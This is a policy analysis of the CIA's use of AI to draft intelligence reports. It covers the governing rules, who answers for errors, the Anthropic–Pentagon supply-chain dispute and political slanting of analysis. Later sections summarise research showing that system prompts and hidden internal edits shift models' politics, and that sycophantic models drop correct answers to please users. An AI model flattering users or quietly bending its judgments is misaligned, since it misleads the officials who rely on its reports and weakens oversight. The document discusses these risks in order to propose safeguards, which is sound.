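Targeting and analysis also share a problem with record-keeping. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. If the CIA could not tell which of its wrong reports AI had helped write, it could not learn whether AI was making such reports more common.

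### What the rules say about AI-written intelligence

When the CIA produced its first AI-written report, in 2025 or early 2026, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned agencies from distributing reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless a warning made this clear to readers.

The framework also classed using AI as the "sole means" of producing and distributing finished intelligence as "high impact" by default. For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its users, counter automation bias and establish who was accountable. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these steps for up to a year and could renew the waiver.

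Both rules applied only to work done entirely by AI, so probably neither applied if a CIA officer corrected the draft. If Semafor was right that no human took part, the report needed a warning before anyone distributed it, even if it was a raw intelligence report. The additional safeguards would have applied only if it was a finished assessment. Ellis does not appear to have said whether the report carried a warning.

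It is unclear whether the framework still applies. On June 5, 2026, two months after Ellis's speech, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the memorandum on which the framework was based, "and associated guidance." It also ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by September 3. NSPM-11 does not mention AI-written analysis.

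Yet an official web page, *SI Ethics*, still lists the framework, with "AI" in its title changed to "SI." "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the administration's name for AI since late September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Somebody therefore changed the title months after Trump rescinded the guidance. The agencies may still use the framework, or somebody may have replaced "AI" across the site without checking what was in force.

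ICD 505 has its own legal basis, so it probably survives, but it directs agencies to take their risk rules from the framework. A federal statute also requires standards for testing AI models, including their accountability and trustworthiness, in proportion to their risk, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense*. A model can pass these tests and still write a bad report, and the published part of the statute's text on testing does not specify who should answer for one.

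Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, discuss the new memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz sees more continuity than change, because both administrations wanted people to remain accountable for AI. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. Both can be right, since the memorandum keeps the principle of accountability but leaves most of the procedure to later documents.

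### Who answers for a wrong report

Suppose the president evacuates US citizens from Arland because an AI-drafted assessment wrongly predicted an attack. ICD 505 holds intelligence staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis that uses AI, but doesn't specify which staff. When a person writes the draft, that person is the obvious first candidate to hold accountable. If an AI agent wrote it, the closest equivalent to an author could be the analyst who asked the question, the engineer who set up the search or the supervisor who approved the result.

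The directive requires each agency's chief AI officer to set up a process for identifying who is accountable when AI produces something inaccurate. The CIA does not appear to have published its process. A fair one would consider how much time the reviewer had. Blaming an analyst who had 12 minutes to check 40 claims would punish the person least able to prevent the mistake and excuse the manager who set the quota.

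Supervisors share the responsibility, because the CIA treats a finished assessment as the agency's product rather than the author's. With AI, the analyst may trust the software's citations while the supervisor trusts that the analyst opened them, so nobody reads the port employee's report.

The agency's director ranks above them. The June memorandum makes agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI doesn't censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and that its use respects privacy and civil liberties. It contains nothing about accountability for inaccurate analysis. The CIA's director can still withdraw a bad report, as Ratcliffe did with some of the 19 products he acted on in February. But a director who has promised rapid adoption of AI has a reason to blame the analyst instead of the software.

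Analysts who think a report distorts the evidence can go to an ombudsman, but this works only if they notice the distortion. An analyst knows when a manager tells them to change a judgment, but if software drops the only report on ammunition, the omission may go unnoticed.

The CIA's inspector general can audit programs and investigate misconduct, with access to secret records. The office is therefore better suited to finding out whether the agency followed its own AI rules than to deciding whether an honest judgment about Arland was reasonable. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would give new powers to a separate inspector general, who covers all the intelligence agencies. The bill would also establish a chief AI officer for all of them, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), though ICD 505 already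 requires ODNI to designate one.

The House and Senate intelligence committees can question officials in secret, demand records, cut funding and change the law. Nguyen wants Congress to write the June memorandum's accountability mechanisms into law. Horowitz warns that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Individual members can do little when a department does not want to publish its findings, as the unanswered questions about Minab show.

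Committees also need to hear about problems before they can act. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a proposal for every agency to survey its staff each year about the objectivity of its analysis and send Congress the results. A question about AI in such a survey could reveal that reviewers feel rushed, even if no one has found a serious error.

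US law already requires agencies to tell the congressional intelligence committees about significant intelligence failures, which would probably include a needless evacuation of Arland. The requirement might not cover a wrong AI-written report that nobody acted on. Congress might then never learn that software had written the report, whether or not the CIA corrected it.

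## Whether AI companies can limit what the CIA does

In his April speech, Ellis warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit how the CIA uses AI. Defense One reported that the agency planned to buy from several suppliers instead. Ellis named no company, but he was almost certainly thinking of Anthropic. The day before the speech, a federal appeals court had refused to suspend a Pentagon ban on Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had imposed the ban after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control.

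Neither of those uses has much to do with writing intelligence reports. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon expressly allowed officers to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, so they would not have prevented Claude from drafting an assessment of Arland. But a supplier can also stop selling to the agency, or train its model to refuse certain requests, which might affect an analyst who asks how Arland could make a nerve agent.

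### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic's relationship with the government started well, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but always prohibited the two disputed uses.

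In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. His emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, stayed respectful, but both sides also argued their case in public.

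On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would treat its products as too dangerous to use, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat them as essential.

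Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here."

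Congress passed the law behind that designation in 2010 to let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a 2018 law. On March 9, Anthropic challenged the first designation and Trump's order in a federal court in California. It challenged the second designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

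### What the courts decided

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully (Lin, 2026). In a final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still worried that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery.

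That worry helped persuade the D.C. Circuit, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's ruling describes one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

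Some of the judges' concerns would apply to any supplier. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity is a good reason to test every company's model carefully, but not to single out Anthropic's. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words suggest that Congress had other threats in mind.

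Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

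| Government action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin found it unlawful retaliation and granted an injunction against agencies in the case |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 law | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

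It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August ruling. The government appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court to wait for the decision in Washington.

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. That affects the NSA, NGA and DIA, which are part of the Pentagon, but it doesn't directly stop the CIA, which is outside the Pentagon, from using Claude. Trump's order did cover the CIA, but the CIA isn't one of the nine agencies whose cutoffs Lin found unlawful. The rulings therefore don't show whether the CIA ever used Claude or stopped using it.

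### Whether intelligence agencies still use Claude

At least one intelligence agency kept using Anthropic's models after Trump's order. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted access to it. The NSA began deploying it around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites. In June, Ferreira (2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

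Intelligence agencies also worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. An unnamed official told Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that the model found vulnerabilities within hours, although that does not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The government was therefore relying on Anthropic's model to test its secret networks while arguing in court that it could not trust the company.

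This access was uncertain. Agency technology leaders said they had no clear White House direction on how to get or use Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

Later public accounts don't seem to establish which intelligence agencies still use Claude. When the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, Huamani wrote that the decision let the Pentagon "continue" removing Claude, which suggests that some Pentagon systems still had it.

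The government itself can also cause a cutoff. In June, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited model for the public. Anthropic said it disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An agency that relied on either model could have lost access because of the government's order rather than a whim of the company's.

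### Who should set the limits

Suppose Arland has recruited agents in the United States, and a US agency wants software to look for them in 200,000 messages, some of which are from Americans. If a contract bans "mass surveillance" without saying how many people count as "mass", the supplier's lawyers get a say in whether the search can go ahead. The government argues that elected officials, Congress and the courts should decide this, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance such risks.

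The Pentagon also feared delay. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. If a supplier's objection could interrupt a mission that had already begun, the government would have good reason to buy elsewhere.

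Anthropic's case starts from a seller's ordinary right to refuse a sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin noted that nothing stopped the Pentagon from choosing one. Anthropic also knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. If it believes Claude would choose the wrong target too often, refusing to sell it for that purpose is much like a manufacturer refusing to certify an aircraft for bad weather. This second argument gets weaker as models become more reliable.

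One objection to AI surveillance is that it could reduce privacy without any change in the law. An agency might lawfully buy location records for millions of phones but have too few people to study them. Software could connect each phone to a name, a workplace and a place of worship in an afternoon, so the lack of staff would no longer protect anyone's privacy. The Pentagon said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. That assurance does not cover surveillance that the Pentagon considers lawful.

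This is an argument for Congress to change the law. A contract binds one supplier until it expires, and the public may never see its terms. If the CIA replaced a supplier that banned a certain kind of search with one that allowed it, the limit would disappear without a vote. A statute would apply no matter which model the agency used. EPIC does not think the executive branch will set such limits itself, and says the June memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

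But Congress may take years to act, or never act, and until then a company's refusal may be the only new limit. The fairest arrangement would let suppliers decline work before they sign, require the government to respect their contracts or go elsewhere, and leave general limits on surveillance to Congress. The government should be free to reject a supplier's terms, but not to ruin the supplier for offering them. Anthropic argues in its petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes companies to this kind of punishment, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

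### What several suppliers would solve

Using several suppliers is a sensible answer to Ellis's worry. If one company raised its prices, went bankrupt or refused a task, the CIA could turn to another. The agency would also have more bargaining power and could compare the models' answers.

But changing models takes work. The CIA would have to adapt the co-workers' instructions, search tools and checks to the new model, and analysts would have to learn how that model fails. Trade associations told the California court that the ban on Anthropic had thrown contractors' workflows "into disarray." The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The day after Trump's order, US forces attacked Iran with the help of a targeting system that reportedly still ran Claude.

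Switching is possible, though. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Testing may be harder to speed up. Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, it and the companies hosting the model run security tests and evaluations. Evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of people and with set baselines. Anthropic can't send an update as it would for ordinary software, because each new model completely replaces the old one.

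Using more suppliers makes the CIA less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives the agency more software to test. Suppose the CIA uses three companies' models, and each company releases a new version every four months. If one team needs six weeks to test each version, testing the nine versions released in a year would take 54 weeks, so the agency would need a second team or would have to skip some releases.

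If Anthropic stopped selling to an agency, the agency would not necessarily need a replacement immediately. A model on a classified network stays as delivered, and Anthropic has no technical means of switching it off, so the agency could keep using it if the contract allowed. The agency would lose future versions, which would matter more as competitors improved. It would not have this protection if the model ran on the supplier's own servers.

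Using several models also doesn't guarantee several independent opinions. The models share weaknesses and could all refuse the same request. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers may be willing to accept any lawful use today, but new leadership or staff pressure could change that.

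The models may also depend on the same computers. Nguyen, a former NSA official, points out that cloud companies built the computing power and AI labs built the models (Nguyen and Horowitz). The government is a large customer of a technology it "cannot easily walk away from." Anthropic supplied the Pentagon through partners' platforms.

Suppose each of two AI suppliers has a 5 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing both is 0.25 percent. If both models run on one company's classified cloud, and that cloud has a 1 percent chance of becoming unavailable, the chance of losing both rises fivefold, to about 1.25 percent, even though the CIA still has two suppliers.

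### Whether any company has a significant lead

Ellis has also claimed that no company has a significant lead in AI. If he is right, the CIA can drop a supplier and lose little. Hegseth made a similar point to Anthropic in February, mentioning the many other suppliers available to him. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good." They were asking the government to lift its restrictions on Mythos, so they had a reason to play down its dangers, but many of them regularly used competing models.

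Officials' behavior suggests they saw a bigger gap. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which would make little sense if another model could easily replace it. The NSA reportedly went on using Mythos after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a security risk. Ellis spoke only two days after Anthropic announced Mythos and did not mention it.

Whether a lead matters also depends on the task. The tests by Artificial Analysis showed that some leading models guess far less often than others when they lack an answer. That is a significant lead for an analyst who needs software to flag that it can't determine what Arland intends, even if the models write equally well.

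Ellis's claim is therefore plausible for translation, summaries and editing, where several companies' models are good enough. It is much less plausible for whatever tasks are hardest at the time. One company's lead can be short, because companies release new models every few months, but this helps the CIA only if it can buy and approve the new best model before another company releases a better one.

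### How the CIA buys AI

In the June speech, Ratcliffe said that the CIA used to take as long as 24 months on average to buy a new piece of technology for the whole agency, and then at least nine more to assess its security. He said the process often lasted three years or longer, by which time the technology was out of date.

The CIA has since introduced a new acquisition framework and appointed a procurement executive. It has also let lower-level officials make more purchasing decisions, and its new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. Ratcliffe credited the changes with nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which would previously have taken several years.

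The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* reported that the CIA had cut acquisition time from nearly three years to roughly six months. The prepared text more cautiously describes the agency as "moving towards" a goal of completing most acquisitions within six months, and doesn't make clear whether that includes the security assessment. If the assessment is separate and still takes nine months, a new tool would need 15 months to reach analysts, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos to Mythos 5 in about two months.

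The figure of 400 is a poor measure of how much the CIA depends on particular companies. Ratcliffe did not say how many of the purchases involved AI, how much they cost or how many suppliers they came from. Four hundred small tools from different companies could all run on the same language model. To judge whether Ellis's plan is working, Congress could ask how many of the CIA's important systems would stop working if one supplier left, and how long it would take to replace each system.

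### What the June memorandum requires

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, applies a similar policy to all the intelligence agencies. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to use a range of large and small suppliers. Agencies had until October 3 to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple companies. Where commercial products are unsuitable, agencies may customize them or build their own.

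The memorandum's most far-reaching provisions concern control of AI systems. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on. A company also must not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable for a model already in service, because an analyst in the middle of a crisis over Arland should not find that the software has changed overnight.

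It is less clear whether the rule forbids limits like Anthropic's. The memorandum does not name the company or require suppliers to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was a contractual promise that the company had no technical means of enforcing. A lawyer could argue that such a promise gives a company no capability to prevent anything. The government could reply that a company has that capability if it can sue or end the contract.

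As far as the law permits, officials must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The director of national intelligence is responsible for enforcing this on the intelligence agencies' systems. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for important missions or testing, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. An agency that found Mythos indispensable could therefore ask to keep it even if the government cut its other ties with Anthropic.

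Some of the memorandum's other measures could make it easier for agencies to change suppliers. It calls for standard testing methods and for exchanges where agencies can share models and data, so one agency might not have to repeat all of another's work. It also calls for a plan that should include new high-security computing facilities, which could reduce the agencies' reliance on a few cloud companies if Congress funds them. But the agencies would still need models to run in these facilities, and the government did not build the leading ones.

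## Whether AI makes analysis easier to bend politically

Politico's story on Ellis's speech noted that President Trump and CIA Director John Ratcliffe have vowed to root out an alleged left-wing bias in intelligence. Ellis did not raise the subject, but Politico suggested that fights over such bias may change once AI helps write the analysis. Liberty Nation argued that AI would remove political bias from intelligence reports.

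AI could make a political slant easier to detect. It could also let one official put the same slant into hundreds of reports.

### The dispute over bias at the CIA

Trump promised to "clean out all of the corrupt actors" in the national security agencies when he announced his plans for a second term, according to KWBU's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026). Ratcliffe describes his aim as restoring objectivity. When he retracted or revised the 19 papers in February, he said there was "absolutely no room for bias in our work." The CIA said the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked the papers from hundreds of finished reports before Ellis's review. Trump's appointees to the board include Devin Nunes, a former congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings on Russia and the 2016 election.

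The CIA released redacted versions of three of the papers, which covered women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist groups, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) defends the first paper, which warned in 2021 that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025, a woman who had done such work for the Terrorgram network received a 30-year prison sentence. This one case suggests the subject was worth studying, though it doesn't prove that the paper was well argued.

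Former officials who read the three papers found no bias and said the papers reflected the priorities of earlier administrations, Stabile reports. A former analyst similarly argues in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that a sensitive topic is not evidence of bias, because analysts follow policymakers' questions. Ratcliffe could reply that analysts can also write to please a White House he disagrees with. Outsiders can't judge whether the other 16 papers are biased because the CIA has not released them.

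Critics accuse the administration of politicizing intelligence itself. Curlee, who worked at the White House under both Joe Biden and Trump, describes one case in *What They Want to Hear* (2026). In January 2025 she passed a question from Trump's adviser Stephen Miller to the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies. Miller wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The council answered no, though a yes would have supported the use of a 1798 wartime law. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the answer. He refused, and Gabbard fired him. By July 2026 about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

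The best-known evidence of wider pressure is an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman, which Shane Harris described in The Atlantic in July 2026. Harris reported that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen "significantly" since Trump's return. Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) relays Harris's report that respondents were particularly dispirited by Gabbard's revocation of more than three dozen security clearances.

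The size of the increase is unknown. The CIA has not published the results, and Harris learned of them from unnamed people. The passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* gives no figures and says it is unclear how many employees responded. The survey was also voluntary, so worried employees may have been more likely to answer it.

Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, told Reuters that a separate, legally required survey showed that intelligence staff had begun to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. Himes will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January and plans to investigate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Himes is a political opponent of the president, but the agreement between the two surveys makes their findings harder to dismiss.

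### How AI changes the pressure

Intelligence was bent long before language models existed. Curlee distinguishes four ways of doing it, and each could have a version with AI:

| Method | Human example | Possible version with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | In 1967 General William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam | An official orders a change to the software's instructions |
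| Indirect pressure | The Nixon and Ford administrations pushed for harsher estimates of Soviet forces without ordering them | An official rewords a question until the software gives the preferred answer |
| Cherry-picking | Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office passed raw intelligence to senior officials outside normal channels | An official removes inconvenient sources from the files the software can search |
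| Retaliation | The Trump administration revoked the clearances of officers who had dissented | An official drops a supplier over its model's answers, or punishes analysts who correct them |

The main difference with AI is that fewer people have to cooperate to slant the analysis. Suppose 30 analysts write about Arland and its neighbors, and an official wants all of them to play down the risk of war. The official would have to pressure each of them, and any of them could resign, complain to the ombudsman or talk to Congress. If all 30 use the same AI co-worker, the official needs only one engineer to add a sentence to its instructions: "Treat troop movements as exercises unless a source states otherwise." The analysts could still correct the drafts, but only if they noticed the slant.

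Human analysts don't always resist political pressure either. In Baghdad in 2005, a general used Curlee's laptop to delete a graph that showed attacks rising, an hour before he was due to speak to the president. She printed the altered version for him, but published the story 21 years later. A model won't publish such an account, so someone else has to keep its records and read them.

Those records are the strongest reason for hope. Curlee thinks indirect pressure is probably the hardest kind to prove, because it works by suggestion and analysts can tell themselves they were merely persuaded. But an instruction to an AI co-worker is text, and a log could show who added it and when.

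Investigators could also rerun the software on the same evidence, with Arland's name replaced by that of a US ally, and see whether "preparing to attack" became "holding an exercise." They couldn't run the same test on a human analyst, who would remember the first version.

Software could also apply one standard to every draft, for example by flagging the word "regime" whether it refers to Arland or to a friendly government. This would remove some inconsistency, but it wouldn't settle disputes like the one over the 2016 Russia assessment. Ratcliffe's review criticized how the agencies had produced that paper, yet called it "robust and consistent" with ICD 203, according to an opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). The CIA under Ratcliffe still denounced the assessment as politicized.

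### How far instructions shift a model's politics

Instructions can greatly change a model's stated opinions. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) gave models from seven leading companies a 70-question political quiz, first without special instructions and then with 12 personas, such as a hardline social authoritarian. Each persona was a description of 70 to 250 words in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Ten runs of each setup produced 63,700 answers.

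The instructions explained about 88 percent of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93 percent in their social positions, partly because the researchers chose personas from across the political spectrum. The choice of model explained less than 3 percent of either. This smaller figure is more informative, since a model that resisted the instructions would have stood out. Models refused only about 1 percent of the time, even when the prompt explicitly allowed it.

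The quiz was very different from an intelligence assessment because the models had to pick one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," and had no evidence to weigh. An official who wanted to slant an assessment would also use a subtler instruction than an extremist persona. The experiment shows that models rarely refuse to adopt a political view, but it doesn't measure how much a mild instruction would change a judgment based on 40 documents.

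Better models may not make analysis harder to bend politically. A model that follows instructions closely is useful to an analyst, but also to someone who wants a particular answer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that larger models generally followed political instructions more closely than smaller ones.

People can also shift a model's political leanings without changing its instructions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes doing this by adjusting some of the models' internal calculations while they ran, without retraining them. Such a change would not appear in a log of prompts, so the CIA would also need to confirm that the model it was running was the one it had tested.

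The choice of model matters more when nobody assigns the model a persona. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a task closer to the CIA's work. They described a possible war crime or other violation of international law, asked for an analysis, and then swapped only the names of the attacker and the victim, so an even-handed model should have given equivalent answers.

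Another AI model scored the differences within each of 5,600 pairs on a scale of 0 to 15. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about fictional or uncontested ones. The gap ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points across the models. Sometimes a model refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

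The researchers tested models that anyone can download and turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning, so the CIA's models might do better. But an official could exploit such a gap without writing any instructions, simply by choosing the model whose existing slant suited the official's policy.

### Telling users what they want to hear

The analyst can also introduce a slant by accident. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same political questions in different words, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording alone reversed the model's position in 16.9 percent of pairs for models that anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for closed commercial ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers toward the user's side.

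Curlee says that Miller's question about Venezuela nearly repeated the wording of the 1798 law. The council's analysts recognized what depended on their answer and still said no. A model given the same question might lean slightly toward yes because of the wording, even if no one told it to. At 4.2 percent, the effect would change about one answer in 24. That is small for one report, but an official who can keep rewording the question will have many chances to change the answer.

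Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with its user. It comes partly from training, in which people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *PARROT* (2025) cites a study of about 15,000 such comparisons, which estimated that an answer was about 6 percent more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models showed sycophancy in 58.2 percent of cases. In 14.7 percent, they abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. These rates may not apply to current models or to intelligence questions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that researchers measure sycophancy in at least five ways and rarely ask how people perceive it.

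*A Rational Analysis* describes studies in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. An official who sincerely wanted to remove bias from intelligence might therefore prefer the model that agreed with them most often.

### Federal rules on political neutrality

In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), bars models from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It gives no example of a conservative dogma. The White House budget office left out "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle in its instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence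 Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025).

Those instructions require agencies to write the principles into contracts and collect information from suppliers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of political bias tests. Hickok (2026) objects that the rules let suppliers evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

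The principles probably don't bind the CIA's use of AI in analysis, where it matters most. They exempt national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence activities, although the budget office "encouraged" agencies to apply the principles there too. An AI co-worker that drafts key judgments would therefore be exempt, though a chatbot bought for the CIA's payroll office might have to comply.

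Even if the rules did apply, they mainly cover what developers build into a model. They allow ideological judgments that the user has prompted or can readily see. They hardly address a slanted instruction that a CIA manager might add after buying the model.

Congress came closer to addressing that problem in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* summarizes one clause as a ban on intelligence officers directing suppliers to alter models to favor a viewpoint. The clause itself says only that the section's new rules on AI models do not *authorize* officers to do this, which leaves open whether they could rely on some other authority. It also covers only directions to suppliers, so an agency's own engineers could still change the instructions.

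Trump's June memorandum covers the intelligence agencies, and at the CIA it makes Ratcliffe responsible for keeping ideological bias out of AI. Ratcliffe's critics accuse him of causing ideological bias, and his supporters credit him with correcting it.

### Safeguards for people and software

Several protections would work whether a person or a model wrote the draft. Curlee wants Congress to require written reasons for any retraction or substantial revision of a finished assessment, and to require that those reasons go to the intelligence committees and that dissents be preserved. The same rule could cover changes to an AI co-worker's instructions, sources or model. If the CIA also showed each change to everyone who used the software, the official in the earlier example would again have to get past 30 analysts.

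Labeling documents would also help. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. According to Curlee, the note had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of sources. She would require released documents to identify at least the office and the date. For AI-drafted text, the label could also include the model and a reference to its instructions, so that investigators could find the full record.

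Comparing forecasts with outcomes could expose a slant that nobody notices in a single report. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the software write "60 percent" when the evidence supports 70. Over 200 such forecasts, about 140 of the predicted events would happen, rather than the 120 expected at 60 percent. If the outcomes were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. The same comparison would expose a human office that shaded its forecasts to please a director, though either slant could take years to detect.

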